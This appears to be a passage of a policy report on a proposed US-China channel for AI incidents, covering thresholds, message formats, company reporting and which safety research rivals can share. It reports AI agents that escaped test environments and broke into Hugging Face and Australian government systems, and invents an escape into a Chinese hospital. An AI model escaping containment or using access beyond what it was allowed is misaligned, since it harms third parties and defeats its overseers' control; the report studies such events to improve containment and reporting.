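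South Africa's experience shows how penalties for reporting can undermine a warning system. Its scientists identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19 and reported it to WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations are supposed to prevent this. Governments may not restrict travel more than reasonably necessary, and they must send WHO their reasons within 48 hours, as Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026) sets out. But WHO can't force them to lift a ban, and other governments could see that honest reporting had brought South Africa travel restrictions. Washington and Beijing could promise not to answer an AI incident report with sanctions or new export controls, but each would find that promise hard to keep if the damage was serious.

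Some AI incidents are much easier for outsiders to discover than others. When an agent breaks into foreign networks, the victims may notice before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Other countries may see nothing if thieves copy a model, or if an agent escapes its test environment but engineers catch it inside the company. With *p* close to zero, a government would report such an event only if the help was worth more than the blame.

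## How would an AI incident channel have to work?

An official who wants to warn a rival government about an AI accident needs to know whether the event is serious enough to report, who may send the message, what it should say and how soon the other side must reply. In September 2026 the United States and China promised each other a channel for AI incidents without publishing answers to these questions. The most detailed public proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh designed an alert line, and Sarah Godek and Elmgren designed regular talks that could support one.

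### An alert line and the talks around it

Elmgren and Koh want a dedicated line because they think the existing ones are too slow and too easily caught up in political disputes. The people on those lines also lack the expertise to judge an AI failure, and the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for one. Seven principles guide the design:

- Only the United States and China take part, because they lead in frontier AI and two parties are easier to coordinate than many.
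- The subject stays narrow, and officials use the line routinely so that it is ready in an emergency.
- The governments only exchange information, and they do so voluntarily.
- The line is for dangers that both sides share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by criminals, theft of models by third parties and accidental damage across borders.
- Both governments formally recognise the channel, pay for it and provide for its renewal.
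- Civilian agencies run it.
- The governments can later widen its scope or admit other countries.

Elmgren and Koh also propose three tiers, which set out when officials use the channel and how it works in each case. The tiers draw on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, describes information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred, and incident response is containing the damage. Between two governments, the tiers would presumably run from routine exchange, through notice of an incident, to contact while both sides are dealing with one. Elmgren and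 Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like a legal duty.

Godek and Elmgren propose supporting such a line with a standing dialogue, which would have four functions, ranging from agreeing on definitions to reviewing incidents afterwards. A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee subgroups, which the governments would set up in phases. The subgroups would include technical officials, people from industry, and military and civilian cybersecurity specialists. The two governments would adapt existing defence channels to handle problems with military AI in the physical world, such as a stray drone.

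The two designs fit together because the subgroups could write the definitions and forms that duty officers later use. The main risk is that the delegations consist only of diplomats. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, citing the stalled Geneva meeting of 2024 as a warning.

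### Which events would count

Elmgren and Koh's notification threshold requires a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Officials could disagree about whether an incident meets this threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and took control of several of its computing clusters in under 13 hours (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, one American official could have called this a danger to property, while another could have replied that a break-in at a single company did not call for a large-scale response.

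A numerical test, such as a fixed sum of losses or length of disruption, would make different officials more likely to reach the same answer. But officials seldom know the losses in the first hours, and the test would miss a stolen model that nobody had used yet.

AI incidents may be harder to categorise than nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself. Both governments would want to know about such an escape even if it did no damage. Tsinghua CISS suggests organising the US-China dialogue around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse and malfunctions can produce an event with a time and a place, but systemic risks, such as widespread job losses, mostly can't, so they belong in the regular talks.

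Two thresholds would probably work better than one. A danger to life or essential services would trigger an urgent alert. If an agent entered another country's government or infrastructure systems without permission, the agent's home government would send a routine notice within a few days, even if the agent had done no harm. The Medicare breach would have qualified for a routine notice. The number of notices should be manageable. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Only some of those organisations would run government or infrastructure systems, and fewer still would be Chinese.

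Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly hostile incidents that investigators have attributed to a state, because neither government will discuss its own hacking operations on a safety line, and arguments about guilt could crowd out everything else. Washington's use of its cyber link to accuse Moscow in 2016 shows how easily this can happen.

Victims rarely know in the first hours whether an incident is a hostile operation. If the channel excludes such operations, Chinese officials who suspected an American one might stay silent just when an explanation would help most. The exclusion is safer if it applies only once a government has reached a firm conclusion, so that officials can always ask about an unexplained event. An intelligence service could still pass off its own operation as the work of a runaway AI agent, and the government receiving that claim would have to judge it by the evidence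 and help that came with it.

### Who sends and who answers

Elmgren and Koh describe one option in which the State Department would run the American end of the channel. The department already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and it has a new Bureau of Emerging Threats that Elmgren and Koh expect to deal with AI models' hacking abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main point of contact with frontier AI developers, would provide technical support. CAISI has agreements with the major American laboratories to test their models before release.

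In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's leading AI regulator. The ministry has some practice at this, because the head of its arms control department co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. Elmgren and Koh also consider giving the CAC the lead, since it employs people who understand the technology and is close to senior leaders. CAC duty officers could pass an alert to specialists without first sending it to political leaders.

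Civilian hosts may keep the channel out of military disputes but may lack the authority to act on a message. Asia Society finds that, in both countries, the people who know most about testing AI models often lack political or regulatory authority. It lists nine American bodies that help govern frontier AI, including the Treasury, whose secretary has led the talks with China. A State Department officer who received an alert at night might need help from several of them. The Foreign Ministry in Beijing would face a similar problem. In 2001, it took about 12 hours to answer the American ambassador after a mid-air collision.

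Civilians could also be shut out if an agent got into military networks. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, warns that a break-in could reach systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. At the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the civilian director's deputy is a senior military officer. Elmgren and Koh suggest that an AI centre's deputy could come from CAISI. The centre would probably also need a military liaison officer.

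Only the two designated offices should send official notices, because otherwise the recipient could not tell whether a message had the other government's authority. But the information in those notices can come from almost anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that reporting systems can accept reports from users, victims and others as well as companies. This matters when the victim notices the damage before the developer does. The victim's government should be able to open the exchange with a question, without first proving that an AI system was responsible.

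### What the messages should say

Text suits this work better than speech, partly for the same reasons as on the Cold War hotline. Investigators also need to exchange network addresses, times and file names, which nobody can dictate reliably through an interpreter. An officer can send a written message without first finding a counterpart of equal rank who has permission to talk. Al-Sayed sees a further benefit in short, formatted messages, because agreeing on the format makes governments think through technical and organisational questions that they might otherwise put off.

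A written message can also go unread. At 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September 2026, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about its agent's break-in, using an address where the public can send security tips. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability the following Tuesday. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only nine days after the email arrived.

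An AI channel needs people on duty at both ends, and an automatic receipt would not be enough. A duty officer should confirm within perhaps 15 minutes that someone has read the message, and the sender should telephone if no confirmation comes. The confirmation should commit the recipient to nothing else, so that the officer can send it without asking permission.

For the message itself, Elmgren and Koh suggest a standard template that draws on existing schemes, such as the OECD's reporting framework and the AI Incident Database. Researchers use these mainly to classify events afterwards, when they know much more. In the first hour a shorter form would be more useful. It might look like this:

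| Item | Invented example | Misunderstanding it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event and time | AI agents left a test environment at 02:00 | The recipient takes later damage for a second attack |
| Source | A test at an American company | The recipient assumes that a government was responsible |
| Confidence | Likely, not confirmed | A later correction looks like a retreat from a lie |
| Current state | Agents stopped, but software they planted may still be running | The recipient stops searching too early |
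| Technical traces | Network addresses, stolen passwords | The recipient cannot check the account |
| Request | Cancel these passwords and keep the logs | The recipient destroys evidence while cleaning up |
| Next message | By 06:00 | Silence looks like concealment |

The sender should send the report even if some lines are still incomplete. OpenAI learned of the suspected Australian breaches in mid-August but delayed telling the government because it wanted to give a full account, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

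Early messages will contain mistakes, and some will be false alarms. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Stating the level of confidence should limit the harm, because retracting a claim marked "likely" damages trust less than retracting one marked "confirmed". The sender should then give updates at fixed times, perhaps every three hours during an active break-in, even if there is nothing new to report.

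### Keeping the line in use

Hourly test messages kept the Cold War hotline in working order, and an AI line would need something similar. Its staff would also need real messages to handle. Ruhl suggests that the two governments could promise advance notice of major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, much as Washington and Moscow agreed to announce certain missile launches. This would give the staff regular work, but both governments would probably consider much of the information too sensitive to share. It would be easier to start with routine notices about harmless break-ins.

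Test messages show that the equipment works, but not that anyone would know what to do with a real alert. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file "if-then" plans for a set of scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger it, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and the registry's staff would look for gaps and overlaps between the plans.

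Two rival governments could try a much smaller version, in which each tells the other what it would do in the first six hours after, say, criminals stole a powerful model. They might discover that each expected the other to contact the cloud company whose servers the thieves were using. They could then run the scenario as an unannounced drill at an inconvenient hour.

The drill would have to include the people who approve replies. Chinese staff on the US-China defence line answered test calls politely, but nothing happened when the Americans raised something sensitive. A drill for duty officers alone would have missed this problem.

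### What companies tell their governments

Al-Sayed considers the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers a limited model for AI because a government can't report incidents it doesn't know about. American rules require little of the private companies that run frontier AI, and some of the 2026 break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed thinks a similar channel for AI would be pointless without state regulation and ways to hold companies accountable. It might even protect developers by turning their security failures into a matter between states.

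The Australian case supports much of this. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal on 19 June 2026 while researching medical spending. The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and the prime minister's office heard about it around 19 September. OpenAI took up to 54 of those 92 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. A faster line between governments could have shortened only the last nine days. Kwon accepted that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email.

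OpenAI also decided for itself which incidents were serious enough to disclose. Smalley and Greig report that it judged another incident, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, not serious enough because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". But according to Information Age, the agent that broke into the Medicare portal had first tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute, and a government might have wanted to know about the attempt.

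In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' work. When Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked whether it was affected. Four days later, after finding some stolen login details in an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison recounts that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them, and that OpenAI then realised the two incidents were the same.

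The episode is a good argument for sending technical details early, because each company held part of the evidence and they made the connection as soon as they compared it.

Authorities in Washington and Beijing learn of such failures in different ways. CAISI tests models under agreements with the companies. A presidential order of June 2026 started work on a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, but taking part is voluntary. California's SB 53, however, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including model theft and loss of control, and New York's RAISE Act gives them about 72 hours to do so, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. But California's reports go to the state's emergency office, so the federal officer on the AI line might not see them in time.

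The CAC has stronger powers on paper. Companies must pass its security assessment before they offer many AI services to the public. Under cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other operators within four. These rules would help the CAC learn quickly about a break-in at a Chinese hospital, but they are less clearly suited to a case where a Chinese company's agent has broken into a hospital abroad. China's main rules on generative AI also exempt systems that a company has not offered to the public, and the agents in both OpenAI cases were internal.

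The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60 percent of the American firms and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks. These figures cover only public disclosure, and a Chinese company might tell the CAC a great deal without publishing any of it. It might also hide a failure from a regulator that could punish it, as local officials in Wuhan played down the first COVID-19 cases. Overall, Washington is more likely to be unable to report an incident, while Beijing is more likely to be unwilling to.

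Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and that poor information could cause misunderstandings. They argue that the governments should still build the channel while improving domestic reporting, because AI is advancing quickly, a channel takes time to negotiate, and mature reporting systems may take too long to develop.

Their reply is convincing if officials can answer a query by saying that they do not know. It would be much weaker if officials had to answer yes or no, because a sincere but false denial could do more damage than silence. Al-Sayed goes too far in claiming that a channel would be pointless without regulation, since the victim's government can start the exchange and its evidence can help a developer find the fault. The objection about accountability is harder to answer, because governments would probably keep their notices confidential,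 so only a separate law would ensure that the public learned which company had failed.

Mandatory reporting by companies would remove much of the difficulty. Australia is considering it for AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome it. The deadline would have to be a few hours to support an international alert. Under a 72-hour deadline, a company in OpenAI's position could have complied and still reported more than two days after its agents had taken over Hugging Face's clusters.

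### A hypothetical break-in at a Chinese hospital

The following incident is invented, but its beginning resembles the tests of July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on those tests, the company had disabled some safeguards to measure its models' real hacking ability, and the models broke out while trying to solve their assigned tasks.

Suppose that agents in a similar test at an American company get onto the internet and enter the network of a large hospital in Chengdu, looking for computing power to finish their task. Hour 0 is the moment they get in. The company, which has agreed to call CAISI promptly about any escape, notices at hour 4. We can compare what happens if the State Department and the CAC have a text line staffed by duty officers with what happens if they don't.

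| Hour | What happens | With a channel | Without a channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Agents enter the hospital's network | Neither government knows | Neither government knows |
| 2 | Scans and appointments slow down, and staff switch to paper. The traffic comes from an American cloud service | The hospital alerts the Chinese authorities, who suspect criminals or American intelligence | The same |
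| 3 | Chinese specialists see an unusually fast intruder | The CAC asks Washington what it knows and sends technical traces. A duty officer confirms receipt, and CAISI asks AI companies to check their logs | Chinese investigators work alone |
| 4 | The company notices the escape and stops the test | The company calls CAISI, which tells it where to look | The company's lawyers advise it to establish the facts first |
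| 6 | The hospital is still finding planted software | Washington reports that a company's test is the likely source, and lists the passwords the agents used | Beijing asks the US embassy. American intelligence agencies truthfully say that they were not involved |
| 9 | Investigators find that the agents copied patient records | Washington sends this as a correction, because its earlier message said there was no sign of copying | Washington denies responsibility |
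| 24 | The story is in the news | Beijing demands an explanation, and specialists agree to compare logs | Beijing accuses Washington, and Chinese military hackers start probing American networks |

In the version without a channel, the company finally links its escaped agents to the hospital on the fifth day. Its announcement is true, but many Chinese officials take it for a cover story because it contradicts the American denial. Meanwhile, American officials have spent four days watching Chinese hackers probe their networks. To them this looks like unprovoked preparation for an attack, because they still believe their own side did nothing.

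The channel prevents this sequence, but a misreading is still possible. At hour 6 a Chinese analyst could reasonably wonder whether an intelligence agency had arranged for a private company to take the blame. Logs that match the damage would show that the company's agents were inside the hospital, but wouldn't rule out that someone had sent them there. Records of the test from before the escape would be better evidence because they would show what task the agents had and how they got out. A careful intelligence service could forge those too, though probably not within a few hours.

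The word "stopped" could also mislead. The company has shut down its agents, but programs they left on the hospital's computers may still be running. If Washington does not make this clear in its message, the hospital may reconnect its scanners too soon. Officials who already distrust Washington may see the correction at hour 9 as an admission that the first message was a lie.

American officials could also make mistakes. They might suspect that the CAC's question at hour 3 was an attempt to learn about American models. If Beijing confirmed the message at hour 6 and then said nothing until morning, some would fear that it was preparing to retaliate, though the duty officer might only be waiting for permission to reply. A fixed time for the next message would help, even if that message said only that Chinese officials were still considering their response.

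The better version depends on how soon the company notices. Four hours is much faster than OpenAI managed in the summer of 2026, although OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and paged staff for an urgent review. If the company took a week, Washington could say at hour 6 only that it did not know the source and was asking the companies. That would do little to reassure Beijing, but Washington would have no denial to withdraw later. American developers could also check the hospital's traces against their own logs, which might shorten the delay.

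The channel would help least if the agents had read the hospital's files without slowing anything down. The hospital might never notice, and Beijing would then have nothing to ask about. Beijing would learn of the break-in only if the company found it and told Washington, and Washington chose to pass it on.

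## What can rivals tell each other about AI safety without helping each other compete?

An incident channel deals with failures after they happen, while the US-China dialogue could help prevent them. Bessent expects the governments to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, but both exchanges carry risks. To find out whether a model can break into a bank, testers have to get it to hack as well as it can. A rival that learns how they do this also learns how to make its own model better at hacking.

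*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligent AI, so joint safety research might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. Sharing is harder for AI developers, though, because some AI techniques make a model both safer and more capable, whereas learning why a rival's cargo door failed does not help an aircraft maker build a faster plane.

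### How safety knowledge helps a competitor

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes two ways unofficial talks could do harm. Both apply equally to official talks. The first is proliferation, or spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with more military or dual-use capability. One example is knowledge of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they preferred. This makes a model easier to steer and therefore safer, but also more useful to any user, including an army. Research on interpretability, which tries to explain how models work internally, also seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

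The other danger is that a government's rivals learn how capable its AI systems are, which it may want to keep secret. A delegate might reveal this on purpose to build trust, or give it away while describing what a company is researching. If a rival learns that the AI systems running a power grid are easy to fool, it knows where to attack. It may also act more boldly once it is sure what the other side can't do.

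### Four areas of research compared

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine which kinds of technical work carry the least risk of this sort. They ask four questions about each area. Would cooperation advance the most capable AI systems? Would it help the rival catch up or pull ahead? Would it expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the defences of a country's digital infrastructure? And would it give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software? They base their answers on argument and examples rather than measurement.

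They rate research on verification as one of the two safer areas. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, without having to trust whoever made it. The checker mostly confirms what the other side has already stated, so there is less to leak. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. (The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.) The risks are greater when the checking is physical. An inspector in a data centre might notice what kind of security system it has, and engineers who design checks for AI chips may need to know a lot about the chips. A partner could also plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance.

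The other safer area is protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices. These include the safety frameworks AI companies publish and a shared definition of an AI incident. Negotiators would mainly write down what both sides already know. The main danger is political. Governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products, although Bucknall and colleagues think Chinese actors do this only in exceptional cases.

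Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster that two countries built for safety experiments could also train a dangerous system. Software for running tests is less risky, and Britain's AI institute already publishes its own.

The tests themselves, called evaluations, matter most for Bessent's agenda. Sharing how they are done can help a rival improve its models, because testers often use elicitation, which means finding the instructions that make a model perform best. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A precise score for a dangerous skill also gives a target to anyone who wants a model with that skill. Tests for false or biased content carry much less risk, as does research on whether test results are reliable.

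The ratings seem right, but they cover only risks, and Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits to later research. Risks and benefits can be hard to separate. Protocols, for example, are safe to share largely because both sides already know what goes into them, so neither learns much. They are still worth having because an alert line can't work well without them. The favourable rating for verification applies to research on methods, and a government might welcome that research but refuse to let inspectors into its data centres.

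### What the two countries already agree on

Even when a topic is safe to discuss, talks can make no progress because the two sides don't see the same problem. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for shared concerns in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of regulation they mentioned. They called the overlap on each subject strong if most of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if the two countries mostly understood the subject differently. Two researchers rated each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but they didn't calculate how often they agreed.

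| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, opaque models, failure in unusual conditions | Testing, outside audits, registration of models, labels on AI-made content |
| Weak | Privacy | Legal liability, disclosure, limits on data and computing power |

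American and Chinese documents overlap moderately on dangerous capabilities, but they differ in a way that would matter in a meeting about tests. American documents focused on how much a model would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, beyond what they could already find on the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standard mentioned AI-made biological and chemical weapons in early 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference.

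Wasil and Durgin found a similar mixture in Chinese security requirements from 2024, which included warnings about models that can deceive people or copy themselves, but also listed content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system as a main security risk. An American delegate who proposed exchanging safety tests might therefore receive a test of whether a model censors political content.

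Siddiqui and colleagues recommend different settings for different subjects:

- The two governments would discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security, and how to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists.
- Standards bodies would work on the reliability of commercial products and leave national security out.
- Industry groups would bring Chinese companies into their work on labelling AI-made content.
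- Unofficial (Track 2) talks would take up newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain size or using AI to test other AI systems.

These findings are partly out of date. American executive agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the richest source was President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. The Chinese documents contained little about AI systems escaping human control, but Xi has since made human control a public theme. Siddiqui and colleagues also acknowledge that shared wording does not prove a subject is worth discussing.

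### Bessent's two subjects

Bucknall and colleagues count testing among the harder areas, while Siddiqui and colleagues want governments to talk about it. These positions are compatible if officials discuss the rules for testing and keep the most sensitive tests to themselves. Officials could compare which dangers they test for, how long before release they test, who does the testing, and what result should delay a launch.

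Each country could learn from the other. Chinese regulators know what happens when testing is compulsory, while the Americans have more experience testing models for hacking and weapons skills.

However, rules don't reveal whether a test is any good. A company that tests carelessly will find its model harmless, and its government may pass on that result in good faith. The details that would expose a weak test, such as how hard the testers pushed the model, are among the most useful to a competitor. A partial solution is to share the size of the effect without the method. For example, American specialists could say roughly how badly their first round of testing had underestimated a model's hacking ability, without explaining how they uncovered the rest of it. China would still learn something about the model from this.

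Containment is a better place to start, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test. Rules for cutting test systems off from the internet, monitoring them at night and shutting them down would protect foreign networks while doing little to make anyone's model more capable.

Bessent's other subject, human judgment, could mean a policy that people make certain decisions, such as whether to use nuclear weapons. Governments can discuss this without revealing anything technical. It could also mean the technology for supervising AI agents. Bucknall and colleagues think joint work on evaluating monitoring systems carries less risk than joint work on evaluating models. Guest and Williams also list research they think adds little to capability, including detecting unusual behaviour, keeping several AI systems safe when they interact, and discouraging systems from seeking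 too much influence.

That was a reasonable view in May 2024, but it is probably out of date. Companies now sell agents that work for hours without help, and customers will trust an agent with more work if someone can supervise it reliably. Good supervision has therefore become a commercial and military advantage. The US government might still share some supervision methods, because a Chinese agent under better supervision is less likely to break into an American hospital's computers.

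### Sorting possible exchanges

The table below runs roughly from the exchanges that give away least to those that give away most.

| Exchange | What the recipient gains | What the sender gives away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A definition of an incident and a form for reporting one | Fewer misunderstandings | Almost nothing |
| Rules for containing models during tests | Fewer escapes | Some embarrassing facts about past failures |
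| A warning that criminals have stolen a model | Time to prepare | Possibly how the sender found out |
| Flaws that AI has found in widely used software | A chance to repair its own systems | The option of exploiting the flaw, and a hint of how good its AI is |
| Methods for supervising agents | Safer agents | Help in making agents more useful, and clues to evading the supervision |
| Complete tests for hacking or weapons skills | More accurate testing | Ways to raise performance, and a score to aim for |
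| Locations of data centres and reports on unreleased models | A clearer view of its rival | Targets for sabotage, and the size of its lead or lag |

The first two are worth exchanging even between governments that trust each other very little. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes exchanging the last one reciprocally, to prepare for verified limits on AI and to help each government judge whether the other is close to building something catastrophic. This exchange deliberately shows a rival what would otherwise be secret. A government that isn't yet considering limits has much less reason to agree to it, and news of a rival's progress might make that government speed up.

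The case for sharing software flaws is less clear. Both countries run much of the same open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse, so a repair protects both. But intelligence agencies sometimes keep such flaws secret so they can exploit them.

For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 topics for an official dialogue on value and feasibility. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair open-source software. The other six were more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined the value and feasibility ratings, the leading topics were nuclear risk, threats from non-state actors, and keeping AI from helping people make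 biological, chemical and similar weapons.

Kimmel, a former US diplomat, found the participants through his own contacts and referrals, so the poll is only weak evidence. The result is still plausible, because neither government wants a terrorist group to have a new pathogen. But talks about biological weapons could easily move from topics at the top of the table towards those at the bottom. Officials can agree that models should refuse certain requests without showing each other the experiments they use to test those refusals.

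### The locks on nuclear weapons

American officials faced a similar choice over the permissive action link, a safety lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. A web page at Columbia University lists the people the lock should stop, including terrorists with a stolen bomb, deranged American officers, and allies with their own plans for weapons they held under joint arrangements.

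Allied forces were among the first to get the locks. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (The White House, 1962) records President Kennedy's decision in June 1962 to buy them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. In the early 1960s the United States also shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, say this was possible because both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

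Later American governments refused to share the technology with China and Pakistan. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times report on both decisions. In the early 1990s, the Clinton administration worried that the locks would teach China too much about American weapons. Washington considered giving them to Pakistan after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many government nuclear experts supported this because they thought Pakistan's weapons were among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that a transfer would break the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and American law, and others worried, as with China, that the locks would reveal too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis were also wary, because they suspected that American locks might contain a hidden "kill switch" that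 would let Washington disable their weapons.

The law explains part of this pattern. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not exist when the United States shared the first designs, and it restricts the help its members can give to countries it does not recognise as nuclear powers, which include Pakistan but not China. Hostility doesn't explain the pattern, because the Soviet Union of the early 1960s was a far more dangerous enemy than the China of the early 1990s.

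The growing complexity of the locks probably mattered more. Engineers made later versions hard to bypass by building them deep into the weapon, so anyone who explained the lock would also have to explain some of the weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar conclusion from Ding's study, that the more complex a nuclear safety technology is, the more trust and close technical cooperation it takes to share.

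For AI, this is an argument for sharing early, while the methods are still simple. An official can explain the rule "Test hacking agents on a network with no route to the internet" in a sentence, like the idea of a coded lock. A supervision system fitted to the internal workings of one company's model is more like the later locks. It would also revive Pakistan's fear of a kill switch, since Chinese companies would hardly install an American program to watch over their agents, and American companies would be just as wary of a Chinese one.

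Protection against theft may be the closest AI counterpart to the nuclear locks, because here too each side would gain if the other's dangerous technology were harder to steal. Siddiqui and colleagues found concern in documents from both countries about theft of a model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets in training and that are needed to run a copy. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for guarding weights, like the international encryption standards that countries wrote together while keeping their own secure systems private.

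The precedent is weaker as evidence that sharing makes a rival safer. Soviet leaders had their own strong reasons to keep their officers from using nuclear weapons without permission and might have built similar locks without American help.

### Intelligence and prestige

Some critics think that choosing topics carefully doesn't address the real risk, because governments can exploit even a meeting on harmless topics. Delegates can learn from questions as well as answers. If Chinese engineers keep asking about one type of failure, the Americans may guess that a Chinese company has just had one. Each government should expect the other to look for such clues.

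Several safeguards would limit leaks. Governments can agree on topics beforehand and approve what their delegates may say. American researchers who work with foreign partners must already check those partners against sanctions lists and consult export-control rules, but Bucknall and colleagues note that few such procedures consider the details of a particular technology. If the two sides build something together, they can publish the code and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws. Early experiments suggest that one party can also test another's model in a secure environment without revealing the test questions. These safeguards would not stop an intelligence service from trying to recruit a delegate, a risk that Guest and Williams leave out of their analysis.

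The complaint about prestige is harder to address with rules. Kimmel describes critics as arguing that Beijing gives up very little in direct talks and that long negotiations suit a government that prefers the status quo. Either side might want only a line in a summit document or the image of a responsible power. They might even sign a text that they interpret differently, since "secure and controllable" AI can mean AI that protects its users or AI that protects a country's own industry from foreign threats.

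Kimmel thinks these points are fair but don't make cooperation hopeless. He would leave export controls to the economic talks and accept that the two sides will never agree on censorship. A working group on one or two subjects could start with information that each side can share at little risk, and move on to closer cooperation later. Such talks may not need much trust. The unofficial dialogue that Brookings runs with Tsinghua University has, by its own account, continued through periods of high tension because of mutual interest.

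How much the prestige matters depends on what Washington gives up to get the meeting. If the United States relaxed its chip restrictions just to get one, the critics would have a strong case. If it gave up only some officials' time, the loss would be small. The governments could reduce that loss further by giving each meeting a task, such as finishing the incident form or a list of containment rules that both would publish. Several meetings without such a result would be good evidence that one or both sides wanted only to be seen talking.

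## Do forums of many countries add anything to a channel between two?

The channel that Washington and Beijing have promised each other would not have warned Australia that an American company's agent had broken into its Medicare portal. Most countries, like Australia, depend on frontier AI built elsewhere. Several international forums give them a say in how governments handle its dangers, but have so far produced little that an official could use during an incident.

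### What changes as more countries join

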